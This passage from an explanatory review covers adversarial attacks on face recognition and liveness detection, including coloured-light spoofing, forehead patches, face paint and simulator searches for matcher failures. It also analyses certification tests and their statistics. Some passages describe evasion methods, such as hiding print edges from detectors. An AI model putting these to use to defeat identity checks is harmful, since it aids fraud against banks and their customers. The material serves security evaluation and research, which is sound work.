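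In AdvColor, averaging over simulated conditions raised the share of those conditions in which the image worked from 53 to 87 per cent. However, the program then needed about 24,300 queries to the PAD network to find a colour, compared with about 76 without averaging.

In software, the coloured images achieved an overall success rate of 94 per cent. The physical test used photographs of real prints under a real lamp. Only 7 per cent of the prints passed PAD in ordinary light, but 96 per cent did under the best arrangement of lamp and camera, and the overall success rate was 88 per cent.

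The paper defines that overall rate inconsistently. One definition is the success rate against the whole system. The other is the share of images that match the right person among those that have already passed PAD and the quality check, which would mean that at most 0.96 × 0.88, or about 84 per cent, get through everything. Either figure would be alarming for this pipeline, but both come from the arrangement most favourable to the attack. A fixed colour that otherwise reached 87 per cent reached only 42 when the camera was at an angle to the print.

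Commercial products resisted the attack much better. Cao and colleagues submitted 500 photographs to the anti-spoofing services of two companies, which accepted 10.6 and 3.2 per cent. The test put the attack at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the researchers had limited access to these products and had to choose colours at random instead of computing them. But the products also had protections that the research pipeline lacked. One required more of the scene around the face, which exposed the edges of the paper, and another often rejected pictures taken in coloured light before analysing them.

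Academic researchers have mostly tried to make patterns invisible, so Cao and colleagues also asked 40 people working in the industry which attacks worried them. Of these, 78 per cent thought visible attacks were more harmful than invisible ones, and 98 per cent thought they were easier to carry out. Half said that customers had already reported problems with visible attacks. The respondents cared most about whether an attack used cheap equipment and could be repeated quickly, and much less about whether a person could see the pattern.

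The survey collected opinions from anonymous respondents, recruited through a crowd-work website, who had seen descriptions of the attacks and their success rates before they answered. Its conclusion that cheap, visible attacks threaten real products more than invisible ones is still plausible. Many face recognition systems operate with nobody watching, so invisibility gains the attacker nothing there, and a plain printed photograph opened most of the phones in the British consumer tests. The conclusion is well supported for prints. For coloured light, the two commercial results suggest a smaller danger than the 88 per cent figure does.

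### Tests before real cameras in 2025 and 2026

Three recent studies tried computed patterns on people in front of cameras, but only for concealment. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) used a printed grey patch for the forehead. *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) used a pattern displayed on a phone held near the mouth. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) used stripes and chevrons painted on faces. The table gives the share of attempts in which the system failed to recognise the person.

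| Study | Model attacked | In software | Before a camera | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaznacheev and colleagues | ArcFace, used to compute the patch | 69–81% of pairs | 63–72% of frames | 10 |
| Kaznacheev and colleagues | FaceNet, not used to compute it | 86–87% of pairs | 92–99% of frames | 10 |
| Leonenkova and colleagues | Commercial camera | Not measured | 48–56% of trials | 5 |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | Ten networks, average | 74% of comparisons | 20% of comparisons | 20 |

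The forehead patch is a black-box attack. The program had access only to ArcFace's similarity scores, so it started with a blank patch, tried random additions and kept whichever lowered the score most. The finished patch works for anyone and doesn't have to be recomputed for each wearer.

The software and camera columns measure different things, so the apparently better camera result on FaceNet may not mean the patch worked better there. The software test counted pairs that fell below the match threshold. The camera test counted video frames in which the system picked the wrong person from a database, which can happen even when the wearer's own score stays above the threshold. Kaznacheev and colleagues also give no error rate for the same ten people without the patch.

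Their software controls are more informative. A plain grey rectangle hid people from ArcFace in 2.3 per cent of pairs, and a piece of a stranger's forehead did so in 5.7 per cent. The patch hid them in 80.7 per cent of pairs on that collection, so the computed pattern was clearly responsible for most of the effect. On FaceNet, however, the stranger's forehead alone hid people in 68.2 per cent of pairs, against 86.4 per cent for the patch. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore show only that FaceNet is bad at recognising people whose foreheads are covered. Kaznacheev and colleagues acknowledge that a human guard would probably notice the patch.

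Leonenkova and colleagues' study is the only one of the three to attack a commercial camera whose software the researchers could not inspect. They computed each pattern on ArcFace, MagFace and CosFace together, made five patterns for each of the five volunteers, and tried each pattern five times, giving 125 trials per method. Patterns from three earlier methods, displayed on the same phone, succeeded in 24 to 28 per cent of trials, and those from the new method in 48 or 56 per cent, depending on the version. The camera still found a face each time the attack worked, so the failure was in recognition, not detection. The researchers report that a blank screen or random pattern did not have this effect, but give no rate for either.

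The program penalised abrupt changes between pixels in only one of the two versions. That version did better on the camera and on both of the other systems tested, Face++ and MobileFaceNet, although Leonenkova and colleagues argue that a screen makes the penalty unnecessary and that dropping it improves transfer. The test involved only five people, so the difference may be due to chance. The paper reports similarity scores but no success rates for Face++ and MobileFaceNet, so the camera's success rate cannot be compared with theirs. It is also unclear who would use the attack, because a person whom the camera failed to recognise at a locked door would not be let in. Concealment is more useful against a watchlist, but holding a phone in front of the mouth might draw attention there.

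Borsukiewicz and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how results differ between software and camera, because they followed the same pattern through each stage. They first computed designs by laying them over photographs, keeping them simple enough for anyone to paint on in 5 to 10 minutes. An image generator then produced realistic pictures of people wearing the most promising designs. Finally, three painters applied a selection to 20 volunteers, who posed for 1,120 photographs at five angles and two distances, with and without paint.

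In the generated pictures, the best pattern cut the ten networks' average accuracy at matching a person to themselves to 26 per cent. On painted faces it cut accuracy only to 80 per cent, compared with 99.5 per cent on bare faces and 95 per cent with a random pattern. The computed pattern therefore worked better than a random one, but it lost most of the effect it had in the generated pictures.

Networks also varied widely around the average. One version of FaceNet recognised only 49 per cent of painted faces, while four of the ten networks recognised at least 94 per cent. The simulation correctly predicted that the computed patterns would beat the random one, but it was a poor guide to which networks would fail, although Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that it generally ranks both patterns and networks correctly. IResNet100 had an accuracy of 12 per cent on the generated pictures, among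 the lowest, but 95 per cent on real painted faces, so a developer who relied on the generated pictures would have replaced one of the more robust networks.

The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, which helped the matchers. Paint lowered the similarity scores of genuine pairs considerably, but often not below the threshold, so more matches might have failed with blurred surveillance images or a stricter threshold. Several volunteers said Face ID would not unlock their phones while they were painted. The researchers did not count these failures, but they suspect the phones use strict thresholds. If so, searches of very large galleries, which also need strict thresholds, may be easier to evade than the 80 per cent suggests.

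## How can a face simulator find the cases on which a matcher fails?

Besides failing on patterns computed to fool it, a matcher can fail on a bare face if the face has an unusual shape or the head is turned at an awkward angle. Collections of test photographs reveal few of these failures because they cover a limited range of people, poses and lighting. A simulator can render any combination of its parameters, so a program can search for the combinations that the matcher gets wrong.

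Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues first fully described this method in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022.

### Changing the face instead of the pixels

Their simulator uses FLAME, a model of the human head derived from 3,800 three-dimensional scans. It starts from an average head and adds weighted components:

$$\text{head}=\text{average head}+\beta_1S_1+\beta_2S_2+\beta_3S_3+\dots$$

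Each component *S* is one way in which heads differ. The first two roughly control the height and width of the face, and the fourth can tuck in the jaw. A second set of weights controls the skin, and further parameters set the expression, pose and light, producing faces that don't belong to real people. The main experiments kept each weight within two standard deviations of the average, so no single feature was very extreme, although a face with many weights near their limits would still be rare.

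For each test, the program renders one head twice, once from the front and once turned, and the matcher compares the two pictures. The correct answer is known to be a match because both pictures show the same head.

An ordinary test estimates how often a matcher is wrong on average. Simulated adversarial testing looks for the settings on which it is most wrong:

$$\max_{\rho\in C}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q(x,y\mid\rho)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

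Here ρ is the list of simulator parameters and *C* is the set of permitted values. The simulator *q* produces the pictures *x* and the right answer *y*, *f* is the matcher, and the loss *L* measures how wrong its answer is. For each ρ, the formula averages the loss over anything the simulator leaves to chance. A matcher that is right on 999 of 1,000 heads and badly wrong on the last has a low average risk and a high worst-case risk. Ruiz and colleagues stopped each search at the first pair on the wrong side of the match threshold rather than looking for the true maximum.

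### The search, step by step

A program that designs wearable patterns can follow a gradient back through a differentiable renderer, but many simulators do not provide gradients. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) explain in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* that photorealistic platforms such as Unreal Engine lack them, and they connect Unreal Engine to a renderer that has them. Ruiz and colleagues used a search method that needs only the matcher's scores, so it works with either kind of simulator.

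The method is called policy gradient. The program keeps a bell-shaped distribution of parameter settings and gradually moves its centre:

1. It draws several settings at random around the current centre.
2. It renders a pair of pictures for each setting and has the matcher compare them.
3. If any pair gives a wrong answer, it records the setting and stops.
4. Otherwise it gives each setting a reward, then moves the centre towards settings that earned more than a baseline, such as the average, and away from those that earned less.
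5. It repeats the process until it finds a failure or reaches its limit, which was 200 iterations in these experiments.

For a bell curve of fixed width, the fourth step becomes

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu+\frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\rho_k-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,(R_k-b)$$

where μ is the centre, η the step size, *K* the number of settings drawn, σ² the variance of the curve, *R<sub>k</sub>* the reward and *b* the baseline. The reward has to rise with the loss. The paper's text defines it as the negative of the loss, which would send the search towards the faces that the matcher finds easiest. This is presumably a slip, since the reported searches did find failures.

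Suppose the simulator has only two parameters, jaw and nose, and the match threshold is 0.30. Unknown to the program, the similarity between the two pictures is 0.50 − 0.3 × jaw + 0.1 × nose. The reward is 1 minus the similarity, the variance is 0.05 and the step size is 1. The centre starts at (0, 0), and the program draws four settings:

| Jaw | Nose | Similarity | Reward | Reward minus the average of 0.50 |
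|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.54 | +0.04 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.42 | 0.58 | +0.08 |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.54 | 0.46 | −0.04 |

All four pairs match, so the program has not found a failure yet. For the jaw, it divides each draw by 0.05, multiplies by the last column and averages the results: (0.16 + 0.32 + 0.32 + 0.16) / 4 = 0.24. For the nose, the same calculation gives (0.16 − 0.32 − 0.32 + 0.16) / 4 = −0.08. The centre moves to (0.24, −0.08), where the similarity is 0.42.

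If the next draws lie at the same distances from the new centre, the lowest similarity in the second round is 0.34, and the centre moves to (0.48, −0.16). In the third round, the setting (0.68, −0.36) gives a similarity of 0.26, so the matcher rejects two pictures of the same head and the search stops after 12 pairs.

### From one failure to a region

A matcher might fail on a simulated face only at one exact combination of parameter values. To find out how far a failure extends, Ruiz and colleagues used a flood fill, the technique behind the paint-bucket tool in drawing software. The program lays a grid over the parameters around the failing face and tests each neighbouring point, one step up or down in one parameter. Whenever a neighbour also fails, the program adds it to the failure region and tests its untested neighbours, stopping when none are left.

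In the example, with a grid step of 0.1, lowering the jaw value from 0.68 to 0.58 gives a similarity of 0.29, which is another failure. Lowering it again to 0.48 gives 0.32, which is a match, so the failure region ends there in that direction.

The fill maps only the region connected to its starting point, and the computation required grows very quickly with the number of parameters. With 62 parameters, a grid with three values for each has about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> points. Ruiz and colleagues mapped a region using two parameters, one for shape and one for texture, comparing a frontal picture with a profile whose jaw was open. Only one of the four networks they examined had a failure region there, and another stayed far above the threshold throughout. All four had learned from the same photographs, and Ruiz and colleagues have no tested explanation for the difference. Their claim that failures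 usually form connected regions is plausible, but the mapped evidence for it comes from one network and two parameters.

### How to read the failure rates

In the first large experiment, the program could change 15 shape weights and 15 texture weights. The matcher was 99.1 per cent accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of real photographs, and correctly matched 99 of 100 randomly drawn heads. But Ruiz and colleagues then ran 100 searches and reported an accuracy of 36 per cent.

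That 36 per cent is the share of searches that ended without finding a failure. Unlike ordinary accuracy, it depends on how long the searches may run, and any matcher that sometimes fails would score lower if they ran longer. If 1 per cent of random heads fail, 200 random draws will include at least one failure 87 per cent of the time. A purely random search would then have scored 13 per cent, lower than the directed search. The true failure rate may be much smaller than 1 per cent, since that figure comes from a single failure in 100 heads, but the drop from 99 to 36 does not measure how much harder the searched faces are.

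The second experiment used four networks and 62 parameters (30 for shape, 30 for texture and two for the angle of the head). The paper reports that accuracy was 99.8 to 100 per cent when the parameters were drawn uniformly at random, but 34 to 58 per cent under the search. The table restates those accuracies as failures found. Random optimisation, a simpler search, takes random steps and keeps those that help.

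| Network | Even random draws that failed, of 1,000 | Bell-curve random draws that failed, of 1,000 | Random optimisation runs that found a failure, of 100 | Policy-gradient searches that found a failure, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 51 |
| CosFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 43 |
| ArcFace, SE-CBAM-ResNet50 | 2 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 0 | 2 | 4 | 42 |

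On the first network, the searches found 51 failures in 12,587 iterations, while 1,000 evenly distributed random draws found one. The paper presents this as a large gain in efficiency. The searches' failure rate is about four times higher, but that ratio depends on a single random failure. With so little data, the true rate for random draws could be anywhere between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180, and at the upper end random testing would do as well as the search. Pooling the four networks gives a firmer comparison. Random draws found 4 failures in 4,000, and at that rate 200 draws would find a failure about 18 per cent of the time, whereas about half of the searches found one.

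Random draws from a bell curve are a much stronger baseline. On the first network, 7 of 1,000 draws (0.7 per cent) produced a failure, compared with 0.4 per cent of the search's iterations. At those rates, 200 bell-curve draws should find a failure more often than the search did on three of the four networks. This may be because the curve was very wide. Unless the program kept draws within the permitted range, about a third of them for each parameter would have fallen outside it, giving more extreme faces. If each iteration of the search rendered several pairs, as the algorithm allows, its failure rate per pair was even lower. The experiment shows that such failures exist and that policy gradient finds them more reliably than random optimisation, but not whether it needs less computation than a well-chosen random sample.

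An unsuccessful search does not mean that the matcher is safe. Most of the unsuccessful searches got stuck at the limits of the permitted range, on faces that were difficult but still matched.

Many of the faces on which the matcher failed had long noses, tucked jaws, very pale or dark skin, or differences between the left and right sides. The search tended towards particular values of the third and fourth shape components, which change the back of the head and the jaw in ways that are hard to see from the front. A matcher that has only a frontal picture may therefore lack the information it needs. Ruiz and colleagues did not test whether people could match the same pairs, so some of these failures may reflect an impossible task rather than a weak matcher.

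### Two different faces

Both images in every pair in these experiments showed the same person, so the searches found only false rejections, which matter to honest travellers and to people who want to avoid recognition. The searches could not show whether one person might pass as another.

To test that, the program would render two heads and try to bring their embeddings together:

$$\max_{\rho_A,\rho_B}\;s\big(f(G(\rho_A)),\,f(G(\rho_B))\big)\quad\text{with}\quad d(\rho_A,\rho_B)\ge m$$

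*G* is the renderer, and *d* measures the difference in shape and skin, ignoring pose and light. Without the minimum difference *m*, the program would make the heads identical. People would have to look at rendered pairs to decide how large *m* should be. The search would count a pair as a failure when the similarity reached the threshold. Holding the second head fixed would make this a test of whether someone could impersonate a particular person.

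A directed search is more useful for finding false matches than for finding false rejections. At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, 1,000 random pairs have only a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a false match.

Newer studies of generated faces suggest that such failures exist. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) produced faces that look unlike the target, yet Amazon's face comparison service accepted them over 93 per cent of the time at its default threshold. In *DiffAttack*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) guided a diffusion model towards a target's embedding and succeeded in 84.86 per cent of attempts on average across several matchers. A high match score in *DiffAttack* is a matcher's mistake only if people would still say the picture shows someone else.

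Finding one face that matches many strangers is harder. According to *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, earlier searches for such "master faces" adjusted the inputs of a face generator, and on modern matchers the results did no better than an ordinary impostor. A search that first looked for well-placed embeddings, and then for faces to go with them, raised the chance of impersonation by up to 9.5 times within 30 attempts. At an FMR of one in 100,000, an ordinary impostor with 30 attempts succeeds about 0.03 per cent of the time, so even the largest increase would give only about 0.3 per cent. But the earlier searches had missed these faces, so a failed search of a generator doesn't prove that a matcher has no such weakness.

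### When a simulated failure predicts a real one

Ruiz and colleagues state what has to be true for a simulated failure to be informative. Suppose each simulator setting corresponds to some real situation, and let *x<sub>s</sub>* be the simulated pictures and *x<sub>r</sub>* the real ones. Then

$$P\big(|L(x_s,y_s)-L(x_r,y_r)|<\varepsilon\big)>\theta$$

with a small ε and a θ close to 1. In words, the matcher must nearly always be about as wrong on the real pictures as on the simulated ones. If ε is 0.05, a simulated pair that scores 0.26 might score 0.31 in reality and match after all at a threshold of 0.30. A simulated score of 0.20 leaves enough margin to predict a real failure.

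Even a high θ may not be enough, because a search for extreme losses tends to find the simulator's worst mistakes along with the matcher's. If the matcher truly fails on 1 in 1,000 settings, and a rendering flaw makes it fail on another 10 in 1,000, the simulator is right 99 per cent of the time, yet 10 of every 11 failures that a search could find are false.

To check whether weaknesses found in simulation are real, Ruiz and colleagues deliberately weakened two networks. They trained one without photographs of faces turned more than about halfway to profile on one side (side A), and the other without faces turned that far on the opposite side (side B). They trained a third network on the full collection of about 491,000 photographs. The table shows how much lower the weakened networks scored than the third on pairs rendered from 25 heads.

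| Second picture in the pair | Trained without side A | Trained without side B |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile, side A | 0.18 lower | 0.01 lower |
| Facing the camera | 0.01 lower | No difference |
| Full profile, side B | 0.10 lower | 0.16 lower |

Each network did worst on the side it had not seen, so the simulator revealed the gap in its training. The match between gaps and scores is imperfect, because the network without side A also lost 0.10 on side B. Ruiz and colleagues attribute the weakened networks' generally lower scores to having fewer training photographs. That can't be the whole explanation, since the network without side B had lost nearly as many photographs and scored almost normally on side A.

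A larger limitation of the test is that the experimenters inferred the real weakness from the missing photographs and did not measure it on real turned faces. They had a good reason to test only pose, which is a single number that software can estimate from any photograph. Shape and skin involve dozens of numbers, so almost no real person will closely resemble a given rendered head. A tester can confirm a failure caused by pose or lighting by photographing volunteers under the same conditions. For a failure caused by facial shape, the best option may be to search a large collection for people whose features fall in or near the failure region.

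*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, July 2026) tests how well synthetic faces predict results on real ones, using 24 models, 12 synthetic collections and seven real ones. The two best synthetic collections, MorphFace and Vec2Face, produced model rankings close to those from the real collections, with an average rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the same order. Two collections built for testing reached only 0.03 and −0.52. Realism was not a sufficient guide, because another collection was statistically closer to real photographs than Vec2Face but produced a less accurate ranking.

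The best collections were better at predicting how the models would rank than what their error rates would be. At a threshold strict enough to allow no false matches, the false non-match rates on MorphFace and Vec2Face differed from those on real photographs by about 24 percentage points on average. Results from real collections also differ most from one another at this threshold.

*On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (Apila, 2026) found one likely source of such errors. The single matcher tested gave synthetic strangers similarity scores that were too high, averaging 0.107 in one collection and 0.199 in another, compared with 0.015 in two real collections. A threshold set on the first synthetic collection for an FMR of 0.1 per cent gave an FMR of only 0.0007 per cent on real, controlled portraits, about 140 times lower than intended, though it rejected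 no genuine pairs there. A threshold set for the same rate on both synthetic collections together rejected 14 per cent of genuine pairs in more varied photographs. If rendered heads are also too alike, a simulated search for false matches will exaggerate the risk of them.

### Searching from real photographs

One way to narrow the gap is to start from a photograph of a real person. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network. For each photograph, it found the list of numbers from which the network reproduces it, then changed those numbers to make the face match another photograph of the same person as poorly as possible. StyleGAN3 provides gradients, so 30 steps were enough, and each search took about eight seconds.

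A limit on the total change is meant to keep the person recognisable. The table gives the share of 372 same-person pairs that still matched after the search, averaged over seven matchers, with the threshold set for an FMR of 1 per cent.

| Permitted change | Pairs from LFW | Pairs from VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 93% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 73% |
| 2 | 74% | 60% |
| 3 | 46% | 37% |

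The last row is the least reliable, though it looks the most alarming. People also became much worse at recognising the person at that setting, so the search had probably changed who the picture showed in some pairs. The smaller changes are better evidence of a weakness in the matchers. Failures found on one matcher often occurred on others too. The matchers may share weaknesses, but a face that had really changed identity would also fail to match on several of them.

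Shapira and colleagues also checked whether the visible changes caused the failures. A generator can hide a faint pattern in a picture, and that pattern, rather than the change in the face, could make the matcher fail. Filters that remove such patterns restored at most 6 percentage points of the lost accuracy. Against an older method based on a diffusion model, they restored up to 36.6 points, so that method apparently relied partly on hidden patterns. The strongest directions of change in the new search corresponded to ageing, pose and lighting. Retraining a matcher on the altered faces reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. All the tests used image files, and nobody checked whether the matchers failed in the same way on new photographs of the same people, taken when they were older or under different lighting.

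When a search changes everything at once, it is hard to tell which change mattered. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) describes a method that instead alters one feature of a generated picture at a time and classifies it by whether it should affect the answer. In the paper's face example, the software under test had to decide whether a person was wearing glasses. Changing the eyebrows, the expression or the sunlight lowered its confidence and sometimes reversed its answer, although the glasses had not changed. A matcher's answer should depend on the shape of the skull but not on pose or lighting. The generator cannot separate features perfectly, and testing single features will miss failures that need a combination, such as an unusual jaw seen in profile.

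A simulator can also measure how errors increase as conditions worsen. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers gradually varied the contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution of StyleGAN3 faces. They searched a database with each version and plotted false positives and false negatives separately by race and gender. A police force could use such curves to decide when an image is too poor to search with. A worst-case search, which stops at its first failure, gives no such cut-off.

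## What do staged attacks reveal about products on sale?

A staged attack can test the finished product a bank buys, including its presentation attack detection (PAD), whereas a search through rendered faces tests only the matcher.

### How a laboratory stages an attack

Tests usually follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). Testers first decide whether to attack PAD alone, the capture equipment with its PAD, or the full system including the matcher. They then choose attack instruments and group them into species. A species is one production method applied to different people's faces, so photographs of ten people made on the same printer are one species and silicone masks of those people are another. Testers calculate APCER separately for each species, so each one needs its own series of attempts.

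Choosing which species of attack instrument to test is the hardest part. ISO explains that testers can recruit a representative group of users but can't draw a representative sample of instruments, because nobody can list every possible instrument. For fingerprints, known materials alone could make tens of thousands of species, and testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations. Even then, the error rates would not apply to a new material.

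Real tests are much smaller. Borgstrom (2025), director of biometrics at the testing laboratory iBeta, describes one in a letter about an identity-checking product from Transmit Security. The testers ran the product in a web browser on a single iPhone. The volunteers whose faces they copied supplied high-quality photographs and videos, so the test represented an attacker with good source material. For each species, or type of fake, the testers alternated one genuine attempt with three attacks until they had made 50 genuine attempts and 150 attacks, or until eight hours had passed. They saw only "Pass" or "Deny" on a dashboard. They made 900 attacks, which implies six species at 150 each, and none succeeded.

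A laboratory also has to report how many real users the product rejected. Busch (2024), in *Presentation Attack Detection*, recommends giving this rate, the BPCER, at a fixed APCER, the share of attacks that get through. BPCER20, for example, is the share of real users rejected at the setting where 1 in 20 attacks gets through. He advises against the equal error rate, which is common in research papers. Few operators would want to run a product at the setting where the two error rates are equal.

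For full systems, the 2023 edition of the standard added a measure that combines both kinds of failure:

$$\text{RIAPAR}(\tau)=\text{IAPAR}(\tau)+\text{FRR}(\tau)$$

Here τ is the match threshold and FRR is the share of genuine attempts that the system rejects. Suppose a strict threshold accepts 2 per cent of masks and rejects 12 per cent of real users, while a looser one accepts 5 per cent of masks and rejects 3 per cent of real users. The sums are 14 and 8, so the looser setting scores better. The measure exposes products that achieve security by rejecting genuine customers, but it gives a successful fraud the same weight as a customer who has to try again, and a bank may consider the fraud more serious.

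### What a pass certifies

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no difficulty levels or pass marks. According to Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta*, iBeta devised its own, and they became the industry's unofficial standard. Paravision reports that a product must have an APCER of 0 per cent to pass, while its BPCER often only has to be 15 per cent or lower. Paravision has an interest in how iBeta's test compares with the government's, because it sells PAD software and did well in the government test.

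iBeta's levels differ in how much effort the attacker makes. Level 1 uses simple, readily available methods, with the eight-hour limit for each species. Level 2 covers more demanding attacks but still limits the testers' time and money. Level 3, which iBeta introduced for faces in 2025, relaxes those limits. Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored article, reports that the testers use custom-made, hyper-realistic masks and pieces by artists that imitate the movements an active system asks for. They also adjust the lighting and surroundings to suit the product under attack.

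A Level 1 pass therefore means that one version of a product, on the device tested, stopped every attack made with a few cheap instruments. Customers may learn much less about how often it rejects genuine users. Borgstrom's public letter gives the APCER, but the BPCER appears only in the full report. If the BPCER limit was 15 per cent, a product could reject 45 of the 300 bona fide presentations in a test of that size and still pass.

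Other schemes use different measures. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes login without passwords, publishes *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). In 2021 it introduced two levels, which allowed an IAPAR of up to 15 and 7 per cent, but it has since reorganised them. It also cut the number of people enrolled for the attack tests from 25 to 15 and later added deepfake videos. FIDO's IAPAR limits are not directly comparable with iBeta's zero, because IAPAR also depends on the matcher and each laboratory chooses its own attack instruments. iBeta (2022) notes that phones with face recognition on the device have their own standard for full-system tests, ISO/IEC 30107-4.

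### What zero successes in 150 attempts proves

A product that stops 150 attacks out of 150 may still let some through. If its true APCER for that species is *p*, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of 150 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>150</sup>. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce such a run one time in 20:

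$$(1-p)^{150}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/150}\approx 0.02$$

The true rate may therefore still be 2 per cent. The shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives the same answer (3/150).

If 2 per cent of attempts get past PAD, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within about 35 attempts. A service can limit attempts on each account, but a criminal with many stolen identities can spread them out. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Every 150 attempts can take up to eight hours, so testing a single species could take 160 hours.

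Pooling the results for all six species limits their average success rate more tightly than the rate for any one of them. Zero successes in 900 attempts puts the average below about 0.33 per cent, but one species could still have a rate of 2 per cent if the others were at zero.

The calculation also assumes that every attempt is independent, which can make the results look more certain than they are. If a laboratory presents five masks 30 times each, and each mask either always works or never does, the 150 attempts provide no more evidence than five would. The upper limit is then 45 per cent. Real instruments fall between these extremes, so ISO ties the uncertainty to the number of instruments and people in the test.

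Retries weaken the evidence further. iBeta allows a vendor two retries after failures in a preliminary review and one during the test itself. A product that misses one attack in 1,000 with every species has a 41 per cent chance of stopping all 900 attacks. If the laboratory repeats the whole test after a failure, the product's overall chance of passing rises to 65 per cent without any improvement. Vendors will usually try to fix the fault first, so this example is an illustration, not an estimate. The public record shows only that a product passed, so a customer can't tell how many attempts it took.

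### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

Certification tests each product separately, so the results don't show which product is best. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) compares 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers, using about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of real people. All the algorithms were passive, meaning they analysed an existing picture or video without asking the user to do anything.

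The table gives the best result for each type of impersonation attack in still images. NIST named only the types that several developers could already detect well, because it did not want to encourage developers to tune their software to particular attacks.

| Attack | Images | Attacks missed when 1% of real users are rejected | Real users rejected when 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|---|
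| Print or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
| Print or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 20% |

These figures overstate how well the products perform as a group, because each comes from the algorithm that did best on that attack. No single product achieved them all, and only a small share of the 82 showed notable ability. The perfect score on masks rests on 207 images, so by the rule above the true error rate could still be about 1.4 per cent, even if the images were independent.

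The ordinary pictures of prints and screens usually showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. When NIST zoomed in until these were out of view, every algorithm made more errors, some of them far more. Many detectors had evidently relied on the hands and edges, which an attacker can hide by bringing the photograph closer to the lens.

Detecting concealment was harder. On the undisclosed attack type 4, the best algorithm for that task missed 62 per cent of attacks while rejecting 1 per cent of real users. Ngan and colleagues also added up the scores from four of the more accurate algorithms, and the combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack.

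The test is now nearly four years old. It also left out injection attacks, depth cameras and other special hardware, and systems that ask the user to move.

### The Homeland Security rally

The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested newer products at the Maryland Test Facility in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. Earlier phases covered matching selfies to identity documents and checking the documents. The PAD results came out in 2026 with products listed under aliases, though several vendors have identified their own results. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that the rally tested 12 passive and six active systems, each against a minimum threshold and a more ambitious goal.

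Testers ran the passive systems on samples they had recorded in advance. For active systems, people used each product from start to finish, so the test also measured how long this took and how satisfied the users were.

Eight of the 12 passive systems kept their rejections of real users within the threshold, but only Paravision's kept missed attacks within it, with an APCER of 1.7 per cent and a BPCER below 0.5 per cent. Paravision says the next-best passive system missed eight times as many attacks, which would be about 14 per cent. Vendors may have chosen lenient settings to avoid turning customers away, and stricter settings might have caught more attacks but rejected more real users.

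The active systems were more evenly divided. Three of the six met the threshold for missed attacks and two met the threshold for rejected users, but only Idemia Public Security's system met every threshold. The table compares it with the best passive system and with Identy.io's system, the only one of the 18 that stopped every attack.

| System | Test | Attacks missed | Real users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
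| Paravision (P9) | Recorded samples | 1.7% | Below 0.5% |
| Idemia (A5) | Live users | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Identy.io (A2) | Live users | 0% | 3.4% on Android, about 6% on iPhone |

Identy.io's system narrowly failed because it rejected slightly more than the 5 per cent of users allowed. The company's announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), also reports the fastest transactions and the highest user satisfaction. A service more worried about fraud than complaints could reasonably prefer this system to either of the two that met every threshold.

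Results from the two tests shouldn't be combined into one ranking. Paravision describes its software as about ten times faster than the best-performing active system, but its 2.3 seconds is only the software's running time and excludes the time the customer spends taking a selfie, while Idemia's 23 seconds is the whole transaction. The results also don't show whether asking people to move improves security, because Identy.io took part as an active system yet describes its product as requiring no gestures. Its advantage may have come from controlling the camera during capture, which a system that receives finished pictures cannot do.

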